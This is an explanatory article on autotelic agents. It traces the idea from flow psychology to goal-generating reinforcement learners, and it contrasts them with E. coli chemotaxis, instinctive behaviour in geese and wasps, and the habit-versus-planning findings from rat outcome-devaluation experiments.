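# Autotelic agents: systems that set their own goals, and how they differ from systems that follow instinct

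## What "autotelic" means, and the terms needed to talk about goals

An autotelic agent sets its own goals and judges for itself whether it has reached them. The term comes from the psychology of play, sport and creative work. Researchers now use it mainly in artificial intelligence, to describe robots and programs that learn without being given a task. In this literature, an agent is anything that acts on its surroundings and detects some of the results, so animals, people and software can all be agents.

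A bacterium swims towards sugar, a chess program plays to win, and a child decides to cross the living room without touching the floor. An observer could predict each of them fairly well by describing it as pursuing a goal. But it is unclear whether the bacterium has a goal at all. The chess program has a goal that its programmers gave it, while the child has just made up her own, including the rule about the floor.

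### From enjoyable activities to agents that make goals

"Autotelic" combines the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end or goal. In psychology the word first described activities. From the 1970s Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi studied painters, rock climbers, surgeons and others who put great effort into difficult things, often without expecting pay or status, and he called such activities autotelic. Csikszentmihalyi (1999), in *If We Are So Rich, Why Aren't We Happy?*, gives the example of composers, who may write music for money or fame. If they also enjoy writing it for its own sake, the activity is autotelic. He adds that nobody does anything purely for its own sake, so an autotelic activity always has other motives too.

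Csikszentmihalyi called the absorbed state that such activities bring on "flow", and held that it depends on a balance between a task's difficulty and the person's skill. *The Conditions of Flow* follows a boy called Alex who is learning tennis. At first, getting the ball over the net is hard enough to be fun, but Alex gets bored as he improves. Unless he gives up tennis, he can enjoy himself again only by setting a harder goal, such as beating a slightly better player. So an activity that is its own reward stays rewarding only if someone keeps setting new goals for it, and the natural person to do that is the player.

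Csikszentmihalyi came to use "autotelic" for people as well as activities. Baumann's *Autotelic Personality* reports that he used "autotelic personalities" for people who generally do things for their own sake and are good at finding challenges and building the skills to meet them. Belshaw's *Flow and the Autotelic Classroom* quotes Csikszentmihalyi's book *Flow*, which adds that a person with an "autotelic self" knows that she chose whatever goal she is pursuing.

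In *The Autotelic Principle* (2004), Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels and Paris, turned flow into a principle for designing robots. His essay on education, *The Architecture of Flow*, explains "autotelic" as meaning that the driving force (*telos*) comes from the individual (*auto*) and not from outside rewards and punishments. This loose translation shifts the emphasis from an activity's purpose to the source of the drive. His agents need to track their own skill and the difficulty of a task, and to raise or lower that difficulty. They also need a rule for choosing actions based on both usefulness and how well difficulty matches skill. Steels found that they must occasionally disturb the level they have settled on, or they get stuck at a comfortable one.

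Cornudella, Poibeau and van Trijp (2016), in *The Role of Intrinsic Motivation in Artificial Language Emergence*, built a working example, a population of software agents that starts with no vocabulary and has to develop a shared language for colour samples. The task has three levels of challenge: single terms ("green"), terms with a degree ("greenish") and combinations ("very dark green"). Each agent keeps a confidence score between 0 and 1 for its current level. The score rises by 0.005 after a successful exchange and falls by as much as 0.02 after a failed one. A score of 1 counts as boredom and sends the agent up a level, while a score stuck at 0 counts as anxiety and sends it down. The agents decide when to take on something harder, but the researchers wrote the three levels they choose from.

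The current technical meaning is stricter. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) reserve the word for agents that generate their own goals and learning signals. Their survey, *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022, describes these agents as intrinsically motivated "to represent, generate, pursue and master their own goals".

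The word "autotelic" can therefore describe an activity that is its own reward or an agent that makes its own goals. The two often occur together, as they do in the child's game, but either can occur without the other. A woman who plays chess every evening because she loves it is engaged in an autotelic activity, although the rules of chess already fix what counts as winning. A shopkeeper who decides, unprompted, to open a second branch by spring has made her own goal, and may be doing it entirely for the money. The literature on artificial agents is about goal-making. It represents enjoyment only mathematically, as a reward that depends on the agent's own learning, and calling a robot autotelic implies nothing about what it feels.

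### What counts as a goal

An autotelic agent makes its own goals, so which systems count as autotelic depends on what a goal is. Colas and colleagues use the definition of the psychologists Andrew Elliot and James Fryer, who in 2008 described a goal as a "cognitive representation of a future object" that the organism "is committed to approach or ...". Each of the definition's three parts excludes something.

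The first is representation. Something in the agent has to stand for the outcome. Reliably reaching the outcome is not enough, since a river reaches the sea without representing it. One practical test, from the GOAL-Robots research project described on the robotics site Robohub, is whether the agent can call up the representation when the corresponding state of the world is not in view. For example, the child can think of standing by the far wall while she is still on the sofa.

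The object, which can be a state or an event as well as a thing, must also lie in the future. The agent is guided by a possibility, which is why Colas and colleagues call goal-directed behaviour proactive rather than reactive. Jerking a hand back from a hot stove is reactive because it responds to something that has already happened.

The third part is commitment, which means that the representation steers behaviour. *Motives and Goals*, a Noba textbook module, uses a shorter definition that leaves this out, in which a goal is the cognitive representation of a desired state. A daydream about winning the lottery would fit that definition, but it would fit Elliot and Fryer's only if the dreamer acted on it, for example by buying a ticket. The commitment can be to approach something or to avoid it, and the child's game involves both, since the child is trying to reach the far wall and stay off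 the floor.

### Reinforcement learning

Most artificial autotelic agents are reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward. A *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is something it can do there, and a *reward* is a number it receives afterwards. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. In chess, the state is the position on the board, the actions are the legal moves, and the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ends. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward.

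That total usually gives less weight to rewards that come later. If the next rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the agent tries to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ (gamma) is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. The discount matters in a game like chess, where the only reward that is not zero arrives at the very end.

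As Colas and colleagues point out, a standard learner receives rewards for what it does but has no access to the function that computes them. It learns that an action was good when the reward arrives, as a dog learns that sitting was good when it gets a biscuit. It cannot check whether an outcome that has not happened would count as success.

Such a learner does not need to represent a goal either. Its policy takes in the state and outputs an action, and training shapes the policy toward whatever the reward favours. A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current goal as a second input. An engineer can tell a robot arm to put the block on the left, then on the right, and the same policy will produce different movements. This arm represents goals, but someone else has to supply them, so Colas and colleagues do not count it as autotelic. They add that engineers can often make such a system autotelic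 by having the agent generate its own goals.

### Two kinds of intrinsic motivation

An agent left without a task needs some other source of reward. Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does something for the satisfaction of doing it, and extrinsic when they do it for a separate result. A motive can come from inside a person and still be extrinsic, as Oudeyer and Kaplan show in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* with the example of a child doing homework. If she does it to escape punishment, her motivation is extrinsic and comes from outside. If she does it because she wants a certain job one day, the motive is her own but still extrinsic, since the homework is a means to the job. She is intrinsically motivated only if she does it because she finds the problems fun.

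Machines presumably do not have fun, so intrinsic rewards for them need another criterion, which comes from the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. An intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever the information is about. A drive to seek surprising situations of any sort therefore qualifies, but a drive to seek food does not, even though hunger is internal.

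Such rewards come in two main kinds. *Knowledge-based* intrinsic motivation concerns prediction. Suppose a robot with a camera keeps predicting what it will see next. In the simplest scheme, its reward is proportional to its prediction error, so it moves towards whatever it cannot yet predict. A well-known weakness of this scheme is that the robot keeps getting rewarded for watching things that stay unpredictable, such as a leaf blowing in the wind. Rewarding a decrease in error is better, but Oudeyer and Kaplan show that the errors being compared must come from similar situations. Otherwise, a robot that turned from the leaf to a blank white wall would get a large reward because its error fell sharply, even though it had learned nothing.

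*Competence-based* intrinsic motivation concerns reaching goals that the agent has set itself. Suppose a robot picks a point in space, tries to move its hand there within a set time, and then measures how far off it is. If it missed by 12 centimetres on the last attempt and by 7 on this one, a scheme that rewards progress gives it a reward proportional to the 5-centimetre improvement. The robot gets no reward for a point it already hits every time, or for one it misses by as much as before. An agent may be good at predicting something without being able to control it, as a weather forecaster is with rain.

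*Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) separates four things that psychologists have meant by "competence": seeing that one's actions have effects, using a skill, performing well at an intended task, and getting better. The first does not require a goal, because the effects may be unintended. A baby can enjoy discovering that her kicking shakes the cot without having had any goal. Empowerment, a reward for being where one's actions make the most difference to what one will sense later, does not require a goal either. It concerns control but involves no particular outcome to aim at, and Oudeyer and Kaplan list it among the knowledge-based measures. Competence-based motivation in the strict sense adds a self-set goal and a measurement of performance against it.

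This is why curiosity alone does not make an agent autotelic. A robot that earns reward for surprise may explore a whole building with a policy whose only input is the current state. Nothing in the robot has to represent being in the next room, even if someone watching would say that it wanted to go there. The robot has no goal that it could fail to reach, and it cannot decide to go back to the kitchen, because its policy has no input for specifying "the kitchen". Colas and colleagues make the same distinction, and exclude purely knowledge-based systems from their survey because those systems do not represent goals.

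The line between being curious and having a goal is not always sharp. A curious agent might use a model of the world to work out where its predictions are most likely to fail, and then go there. At least during the trip, the agent has a goal, because it represents a future state and acts to reach it. Curiosity is its reason for choosing that destination over another.

### Four questions to put to any system

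The definitions require a fully autotelic agent to represent goals, generate them rather than receive them from someone else, select among them, and judge for itself whether it has succeeded. An agent that only selects among goals, like the colour-naming agents with their three levels, is autotelic in the weakest sense of the word.

Even if the answer to all four questions is yes, the agent may not have chosen the standard by which it picks its goals. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026), a review of theories of this kind, treats goals as temporary means to a single intrinsic objective. On this view, the built-in objective prevents an endless series in which each goal needs a further goal to justify choosing it.

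For the bacterium, the answer to the first question is no, or at least its swimming does not require us to answer yes, so the other three questions do not apply.

The chess program does better. If it searches ahead, it represents positions not yet on the board and can recognise checkmate in them. It may also come up with intermediate aims, such as winning a rook, but these are instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve another goal. Its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is to win. It did not generate that goal and has no alternative to select. It applies the test of success on its own, but its programmers wrote that test, and the program cannot revise it.

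The child meets every criterion. She has the far wall in mind before she sets off, nobody asked her to go there, she could have built a tower instead, and she decides whether a cushion counts as floor. She may well have learned the game from an older brother. Whether that makes the goal less her own is a question about authorship, which is harder to answer than the other four.

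## Goal-seeking without a represented goal: chemotaxis and instinct

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims towards sugars and amino acids and away from some harmful substances, a behaviour called chemotaxis. After more than fifty years of research, biologists understand the signalling behind it better than that of any other biological system, according to *Mechanisms of E. coli chemotaxis signaling pathways* (Hadjidemetriou, Kaur and colleagues, 2022). Because the mechanism is so well understood, we can check whether any part of it represents the outcome the cell keeps reaching.

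### Runs and tumbles

The cell swims by rotating six to eight stiff filaments called flagella. When their motors turn counterclockwise, the filaments form a bundle and drive the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the bundle flies apart and the cell tumbles, which leaves it in about the same place but pointing in a new direction. Typical figures in *Excitation and Adaptation in Bacteria* are about 1 second for a run, about 0.1 seconds for a tumble, and 20 to 60 micrometres a second for the cell's speed.

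The cell tends to run longer before it tumbles if the concentration of an attractant such as sugar has been rising, but it does not steer. In the simplified model used in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026), every direction is equally likely after a tumble, and only the length of the runs depends on the surroundings.

Suppose a cell can move only left or right along a thin tube, and there is more sugar to the right. The cell swims at 20 micrometres a second, and each tumble sends it left or right at random. Its runs to the right last 1.5 seconds on average, and its runs to the left last 1.0 seconds. An average run to the right therefore covers 30 micrometres and an average run to the left covers 20. One of each moves the cell 10 micrometres to the right in 2.5 seconds, which is 4 micrometres a second. In general,

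drift = speed × (T_up − T_down) / (T_up + T_down)

where T_up and T_down are the average lengths of runs up and down the gradient. These figures ignore the time the cell spends tumbling. Two tumbles of 0.1 seconds would reduce the drift to about 3.7 micrometres a second. The cell sets off in the wrong direction half the time and still covers a millimetre in four or five minutes.

This method works even when the cell senses its surroundings poorly. Endres discusses an estimate that *E. coli* uses only about 1% of the information available from the molecules that reach it. In a shallow gradient, errors make some runs too long and others too short, but they do not point the cell the wrong way. If half the runs in the example lasted 0.3 seconds too long and half 0.3 seconds too short, the averages would still be 1.5 and 1.0 seconds, and the drift would be the same. The slime mould *Dictyostelium*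 is large enough to estimate the direction of a gradient across its own body, which makes it more vulnerable to error because a bad estimate sends it off course.

### How the cell compares now with a moment ago

A swimming bacterium is too small and too fast for that method. Macnab and Koshland (1972) argued that random fluctuations in the number of molecules would obscure any difference between its two ends, and tested whether bacteria compare concentrations over time instead. They suddenly changed the concentration of attractant around swimming cells while keeping it uniform. The cells swam smoothly after a rise and tumbled after a fall, and in both cases later returned to normal. After a rise, they behaved as though they were getting closer to food, even though the concentration was the same in every direction.

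The cell makes this comparison chemically, using receptor proteins that cross its membrane. Attractant molecules bind to the receptors' outer ends. The two most common types, Tar and Tsr, respond mainly to the amino acids aspartate and serine, respectively. Inside the cell, the receptors control the enzyme CheA, which, when active, passes phosphate groups to a small protein, CheY. CheY carrying a phosphate drifts to the motors and makes them more likely to turn clockwise, which causes the cell to tumble. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphates so that old signals don't linger. When attractant binds, CheA becomes less active, so less CheY carries phosphate and the run continues.

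With these parts alone, a cell in a rich solution would keep running whether conditions were improving or not. Two more enzymes prevent this by changing the receptors. CheR adds small chemical tags called methyl groups, which make CheA more active, and CheB removes them. CheB works faster when CheA is active, so when attractant suppresses CheA, CheB slows down too. Methyl groups then build up, and CheA gradually returns to its usual activity. This is negative feedback, in which a change sets off a process that opposes it.

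The delay in this process gives the cell a short memory. CheA's activity depends on how much attractant is bound to the receptors, which reflects the current concentration, and on how many methyl groups the receptors carry, which reflects the concentration a little earlier. As the cell swims up a gradient, methylation lags behind the rising concentration, so CheA stays below its usual activity and the run lasts longer. On the way down, the receptors still carry methyl groups suited to the higher concentration the cell has left, so CheA becomes more active than usual and the cell soon tumbles.

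*Autotaxis of a Run-and-Tumble Agent via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as a weighted sum over the cell's past. Recent concentrations count positively and older ones negatively, and the weights add up to zero, so a constant concentration has no effect, however high. Mutants without CheR and CheB have lost the negative part. According to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986), they respond to the past second much as normal cells do but make no short-term comparisons. The constant resetting also keeps normal cells sensitive. *An Agent-Based Model of Signal Transduction in Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Miller, Parker and colleagues, 2010) reports that cells can detect a change of about one part in a thousand in how many receptors are occupied, and adapt over a million-fold range of background concentrations.

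If anything in the cell is a representation, it is the methylation level, which could be said to stand for the concentration around the cell a moment ago. But nothing in the cell stands for the sugar's location or for having reached it.

The cell can even follow a gradient without the memory. In *Experimental evolution partially restores functionality of bacterial chemotaxis network*, Kargeti, Kalita and colleagues (2025) deleted the gene for CheR, which left the bacteria unable to spread through soft agar, a jelly they can normally swim through. They then selected for spreading over 30 rounds of up to 16 hours each. The evolved bacteria spread about half as far as normal ones and also drifted up gradients in liquid, apparently by a weaker mechanism that does not depend on short-term adaptation. Strains without CheA or CheY did not recover.

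### Purpose as control by feedback

An observer who knew nothing about these proteins would probably still say that the bacterium was looking for food. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make this way of talking scientifically respectable. Their paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. It classifies behaviour by how an object's output relates to its input, regardless of what the object is made of.

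| Kind of behaviour | What distinguishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The energy comes from outside the object | An object that someone throws |
| Active but purposeless | The object supplies the energy, but the behaviour has no goal | A clock |
| Purposeful, without feedback | Nothing corrects the movement once it has begun | A snake striking at a frog |
| Purposeful, with feedback, not predictive | The remaining error controls the movement | An amoeba following a source |
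| Purposeful, with feedback, predictive | The movement is towards a future position | A cat chasing a mouse |

Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological", which traditionally means directed towards an end, for behaviour with feedback. Their example of a machine with a purpose of its own is a homing torpedo. At each moment, the gap between the torpedo's position and the target controls its movement. Because this present error is enough to steer the torpedo, the explanation avoids the critics' complaint that teleology requires future events to cause earlier ones.

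A machine that uses feedback to chase a moving light can also overcorrect, swinging further and further to each side. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared this to patients with damage to the brain's cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

*E. coli* belongs in the same row as the amoeba, but fits only loosely. The cell detects whether conditions are improving or worsening, but not how far it still has to go. Feedback does return one quantity, the activity of CheA, to a fixed value. But reaching that value can hardly be the bacterium's goal, since a cell in water with no food would achieve it perfectly.

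Ignoring the internal structure has advantages. Rao, Kirby and Arkin (2004), in *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared *E. coli* with *Bacillus subtilis*. In *B. subtilis*, attractants activate CheA instead of inhibiting it, and CheY with a phosphate attached makes runs, rather than tumbles, more likely. The two reversals cancel out, so both species climb gradients in nearly the same way. An account of what they do should presumably treat them alike.

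The philosopher Richard Taylor argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that the 1943 paper's classification was far too broad. He noted that a perfectly still object would count as "behaving" if the things around it moved. The 1943 paper also defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite "correlation" with something else, but it doesn't define correlation. If correlation is read broadly, a car that skids into a tree would count as having reached its goal.

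Requiring feedback rules out the skidding car, since nothing about the tree was guiding it. But feedback does not explain how behaviour can be directed at a goal that does not exist, a difficulty Taylor also raised. A man can feel around in the dark for matches that are not there, and alchemists spent their lives looking for the philosopher's stone. Neither the matches nor the stone can send out a signal, so something about the man seems to make his behaviour a search for matches.

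Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year that purpose is a useful scientific idea only if observers can recognise it from behaviour, without speculating about what is inside. They could perhaps add that the man is looking for matches because finding some would end his search. This is a reasonable answer, but they would have to give up the claim that signals from the goal direct the behaviour. It also works less well for the philosopher's stone, because the stone doesn't exist and so nobody can test whether finding it would end an alchemist's search.

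A definition that requires a representation handles both cases, because people can represent things that do not exist. The cells in Macnab and Koshland's uniform solution differ from the man in the dark, though they may look similar. They went back to normal once their receptors had adapted, without having found anything or given up a search.

### The goose and the wasp

An instinct is a disposition that evolution has supplied, rather than one the individual has learned or chosen. The classic example comes from the ethologists Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, who studied nesting greylag geese in the 1930s. When a goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches her neck, puts her bill over the egg and rolls it back towards her chest. Small sideways movements keep the egg from slipping away.

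If the experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, the goose usually keeps pulling her bill back to her chest, but the sideways movements stop. So the sideways movements depend on feedback from the egg, while the pull is a *fixed action pattern*, a sequence that runs to its end once triggered. In the 1943 classification, the pull belongs with the snake's strike.

A more famous example is a digger wasp of the genus *Sphex*. She drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside to inspect, and comes out to pull it in. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that if he moved the cricket a short distance during the inspection, the wasp would drag it back to the entrance and inspect the burrow again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter later coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour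 that looks intelligent but turns out to be mechanical, and the story became a standard illustration in cognitive science.

The evidence behind the *Sphex* anecdote is weak. In *The Sphex Story* (2013), the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the anecdote through its retellings and compared it with the observations, the last of which dated from 1985. The wasps do not always keep repeating the routine. Fabre found wasps in another colony that took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds, but the popular versions leave this out. Nor does repetition show that a wasp is an automaton, since it may be sensible for her to check the burrow each time she finds the cricket out of place. The goose is better evidence for a rigid sequence, though only for one part of one action.

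### Does the bacterium have a goal?

Whether simple organisms have goals is still disputed. The argument that they do goes roughly like this. *E. coli* reliably ends up where there is more attractant, from many starting points and despite disturbances. Anything that reliably reaches an outcome in this way is directed at it, and anything directed at an outcome has that outcome as a goal. Therefore, the bacterium has a goal.

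The opening observation is true on average, although any single run may go the wrong way. It is less clear what outcome the behaviour is directed at. Food is the obvious candidate, but Desmond's *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* cites a review that found only a loose relation between how strongly a compound attracts bacteria and how much it helps them grow. *E. coli* also swims towards methylaspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate that it cannot use as food.

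Reliably reaching an outcome doesn't show that an organism's behaviour is directed at it. In *Biological agency*, a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, the biological theorists James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne point out that animals tend towards death from many starting points and despite many interruptions, and that gravity reliably keeps living things near the ground. Nobody thinks that these outcomes are the organisms' goals. DiFrisco and Gawne propose that a behaviour is directed at an outcome if past natural selection favoured the behaviour for producing it.

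This account can explain mistakes. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently because shiny horizontal surfaces used to be water, and swimming towards methylaspartate could be a similar error. The account also fits the bacteria without CheR, which could follow gradients again after Kargeti and colleagues put them through 30 rounds of selection for spreading.

Most of the disagreement is about the remaining step, from being directed at an outcome to having it as a goal. If a goal is a representation of a future outcome, the step fails, because *E. coli* can be directed at richer surroundings without representing them. Sonia Sultan, Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh use a broader definition, in which a goal is a state that a system reliably reaches or maintains by responding adaptively to a range of conditions. The bacterium plainly has goals in that sense, but the conclusion then adds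 little to the opening observation.

DiFrisco and Gawne argue that a general "biological agency" is an empty concept. They recognise two kinds of goal-directedness: adaptation, which natural selection explains, and cognitive goal-directedness, which requires mental representations and may exist in very few species. They think this leaves nothing for biological agency to explain.

Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, objects that these critics' target is too broad, since they say defenders of agency claim that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. Sultan makes a similar complaint in Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026). She describes agency as the outcome of natural physical processes, without conscious desire or intention, and considers its existence a testable hypothesis.

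These replies do not show what we would learn about a bacterium by attributing a goal to it, though they may clear some defenders of the charge of mysticism. In *Quantitative Modeling of Escherichia coli Chemotactic Motion*, Jiang, Ouyang and Tu (2010) simulated cells using only the concentration around them, the chemistry of the receptors and the switching of the motors, with no variable that stood for a goal. The simulation matched the results of a standard laboratory test without any parameters being adjusted to fit them.

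The Quanta essay offers a more sympathetic example, a hare running from a fox. It argues that the hare is really trying to escape, and that it did not have this goal before the fox appeared. The hare's brain and ability to learn may well make it different from a bacterium. But the timing does not, because a new situation can trigger an existing disposition, as when serine appears and *E. coli* starts swimming towards it.

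The bacterium may have a goal only to a slight degree, as an early version of what animals have. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that the wingless ancestors of birds could not fly even slightly. Their comparison shows that calling a simple trait a lesser form of a complex one does not explain how the complex one evolved, but it doesn't rule out that goals come in degrees. Someone who thinks they do would have to say what to measure. Quanta quotes Henry Potter, a researcher who defends the idea of biological agency, as saying that developing such measures would be the main way forward.

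Desmond defends agency differently, though he agrees that being directed at a goal is not enough for it. He compares an organism whose behaviour was shaped by natural selection to a robot lawnmower, because neither causes its own behaviour. He thinks agency begins when an organism weighs several goals against each other and its evolutionary history has not already determined which one it will pursue.

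*E. coli* at least has competing influences. Aspartate, serine and several sugars attract it, leucine and some metal ions repel it, and oxygen can do either. Desmond reports that bacteria "pause" when such signals conflict, which he takes to indicate a balance between goals. He leaves open whether natural selection has already determined how the cell resolves the conflict. He would count it in favour of agency if only an individual cell's particular circumstances could explain what it did, as with a judge's choice of sentence.

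The known mechanism is a simpler explanation. Receptors of different types sit together in clusters, influence their neighbours and act on the same enzyme, CheA. If an attractant lowers CheA's activity while a repellent raises it, the result depends on how strong each effect is. A pair of scales weighs things in a similar way without having goals. Desmond accepts that following rules laid down by selection only imitates deliberation, so pausing alone cannot show whether deliberation is taking place.

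Desmond also argues that selection may be unable to set rules for every situation, because decision problems with incomplete information can be undecidable, meaning that no general procedure solves all of them. But the result he relies on is about finding good plans. A cell only has to carry out the responses it has, good or bad, and Jiang and colleagues could simulate those on an ordinary computer. Desmond wants to explain agency without appealing to mental capacities, so even if he succeeded, he would have shown that the bacterium causes its own behaviour, not that it represents an outcome.

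DiFrisco and Gawne also overreach in holding that we can attribute goals unrelated to fitness only where an investigator can ask the subject about them. By that standard, we could not establish that a one-year-old is trying to get a toy out of a box, even though we could move the toy and see what she does. For *E. coli*, though, we do not need to settle what would count as good evidence of a hidden representation, because we can follow the signal from the receptors to the motors and find none along the way.

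### Instinct without and with represented goals

Chemotaxis and egg-rolling show that instinctive behaviour can occur without a represented goal. The organism does not generate a goal either, because evolution has supplied the disposition.

Selection is less straightforward. In another of Desmond's examples, a gazelle is grazing when a lion approaches, and the gazelle must either keep eating or run. Something in the animal resolves this conflict, but the gazelle need not compare two future outcomes. The grass and the lion could each arouse a disposition, and one disposition could override the other.

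An instinct can also work without a test of success. The goose finishes the pulling movement even when the egg has gone, so she is not checking during that movement whether she has it. *E. coli* has no target concentration and keeps running and tumbling even at the richest spot in the dish.

Even so, instinctive behaviour can have much of what makes goal-directed behaviour impressive. It can be flexible in its means, since a thousand bacteria can reach the same drop of sugar by a thousand different routes. It can correct errors, as when a cell tumbles sooner because conditions are getting worse, or a goose moves her bill sideways to steady the egg. It can also persist, as when the wasp dragged her cricket back forty times. These features do not always occur together. The snake cannot correct its strike once it has started, and Fabre's most stubborn wasp persisted without trying anything new.

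Calling a behaviour instinctive describes its origin but leaves open how it works. A cat inherits its disposition to hunt, but when it chases a mouse it runs towards where the mouse is about to be. It is hard to see how it could do this without representing a position the mouse has not yet reached. If so, evolution can give an animal represented goals as well as dispositions that need no representation. The cat would then be pursuing a goal in the full sense, even though it did not set that goal itself.

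## From habit to long-range planning

Much of what animals do is learned rather than instinctive, yet involves no deliberation. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it expects food and wants it. Or the sight of the lever may trigger the pressing because pressing it has brought food before. The two look the same as long as the rat likes the food. In 1981 the psychologists Adams and Dickinson published a way to tell them apart.

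### The outcome-devaluation test

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. A second group got the same pellets and injections at separate times, so the rats had no reason to connect them. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. Finally, both groups got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*).

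The result is more informative because the lever delivered no pellets during the test. If it had, the rats could have learned by trial and error that pressing now led to something nasty. Instead, the first group had to combine two things it had learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that the pellets are bad. The rats apparently had an internal representation of the pellet even when none was present, as the first part of Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal requires.

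Psychologists call the pressing a goal-directed action if it decreases in this test and a habit if it continues. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a habitual rat that keeps pressing for a pellet it would refuse to eat.

Experimenters can also devalue a food by letting the animal eat its fill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. Before each test they had 45 minutes of free access to either that flavour or another one. After limited training, the mice pressed less if they had just filled up on the flavour the lever had delivered. Each mouse took both versions of the test and drank about as much each time, so fullness alone does not explain the difference.

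### The same lever in numbers

Suppose that pressing yields food with probability 0.8, that the food is worth 1, and that the effort of pressing costs 0.1. A press is then worth, on average,

0.8 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.7

Doing nothing is worth 0, so any sensible learner will press. But it can arrive at the 0.7 in two ways.

A stored-value learner, which AI researchers call "model-free", keeps a single number for each action. After each press it moves that number part of the way towards what the press brought:

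new value = old value + α × (result − old value)

Here α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the agent learns. If α is small, the stored value settles close to 0.7 after many presses. The stored value doesn't show how much of it came from the food and how much from the effort, or even that there was any food.

A planner, or "model-based" learner, keeps the 0.8, the 1 and the 0.1 separately and does the sum when it has to choose.

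Now suppose the food becomes worthless while the lever is out of reach. The planner replaces the 1 with 0 and gets

0.8 × 0 − 0.1 = −0.1

This is worse than doing nothing, so it does not press again. The stored-value learner has not pressed since the food changed, so its stored value is still 0.7 and it keeps pressing. It can update this value only by pressing. If α is 0.1, the first press without a reward lowers the value to 0.62, and it takes about 20 presses for the value to fall below zero.

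The food may also become unpleasant. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a similar lever task in which poisoning changes the food's worth from 1 to −1. With the other numbers above, the planner would rate pressing at −0.9, but the stored-value learner would still rate it at 0.7.

Planning is more flexible than habit, but it takes time, and the time grows quickly with each further step. An agent with 30 options at every step has 810,000 sequences to compare if it looks four steps ahead, while an agent acting from habit only has to look up a stored value. In the simulation, the choice between habit and planning is a trade-off between speed and accuracy.

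### How habits form, and what the test can miss

Adams found that rats stopped pressing for devalued food after moderate training but not extensive training. The usual conclusion is that practice turns actions into habits, although López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a study with a contrary result. Dickinson argued in 1985 that a habit forms when the animal no longer experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets, regardless of how much training it has had.

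Bouton's experiments also show that practice alone is not enough to create a habit. Rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone were still pressing the lever in a goal-directed way after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, although other procedures can create a habit with about 360. These rats had earned a pellet in only about half of the tones. When Bouton's group arranged for every tone to bring at least one pellet, the rats did form a habit. Bouton suggests that rats pay less attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. An unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make habitual behaviour goal-directed again, so the same rat can press the same lever out of habit at one time and in pursuit of a goal at another.

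A rat that keeps pressing a lever after the food it earns has been devalued has not necessarily formed a habit. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluing the food reduced pressing after 16 training sessions, but not after two, eight or 31. A habit would be expected after 31 sessions, but the rats had hardly had time to form one after two or eight. The rats with 31 sessions reliably preferred the lever they had trained on to an unfamiliar one, while those with the least training did not.

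A planner can also keep pressing because it has the wrong value for the food. Balleine and colleagues taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and let them earn a sugar solution this way in a single session. Half got lithium chloride straight afterwards. The others got it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. In a test without sugar the next day, the rats that had got it straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but performed the first action just as often.

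In a follow-up experiment, all the rats had the injection straight after the sugar, and half then tasted the sugar again before the test. The first action also dropped, but only in the rats that had tasted the sugar again. Balleine and colleagues conclude that, for an action some way removed from the reward, a rat has to discover by tasting that it no longer likes the food. Until it does, a planner would still value the food at 1 and pressing at 0.7. The researchers attribute the drop in the second action to a more direct process, in which things close to the food become less attractive when the food does.

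A rat that keeps pressing the lever may be acting from habit or planning with old information. A drop in pressing is better evidence that the rat represents the outcome, especially when pressing is not the last action before the food.

### Two ladders of agency

Habit and planning also appear as steps in larger schemes that rank creatures by how they control their behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett set out the best-known scheme in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) and *Kinds of Minds* (1996). Each step in it is a different way of producing possible behaviours and eliminating the bad ones.

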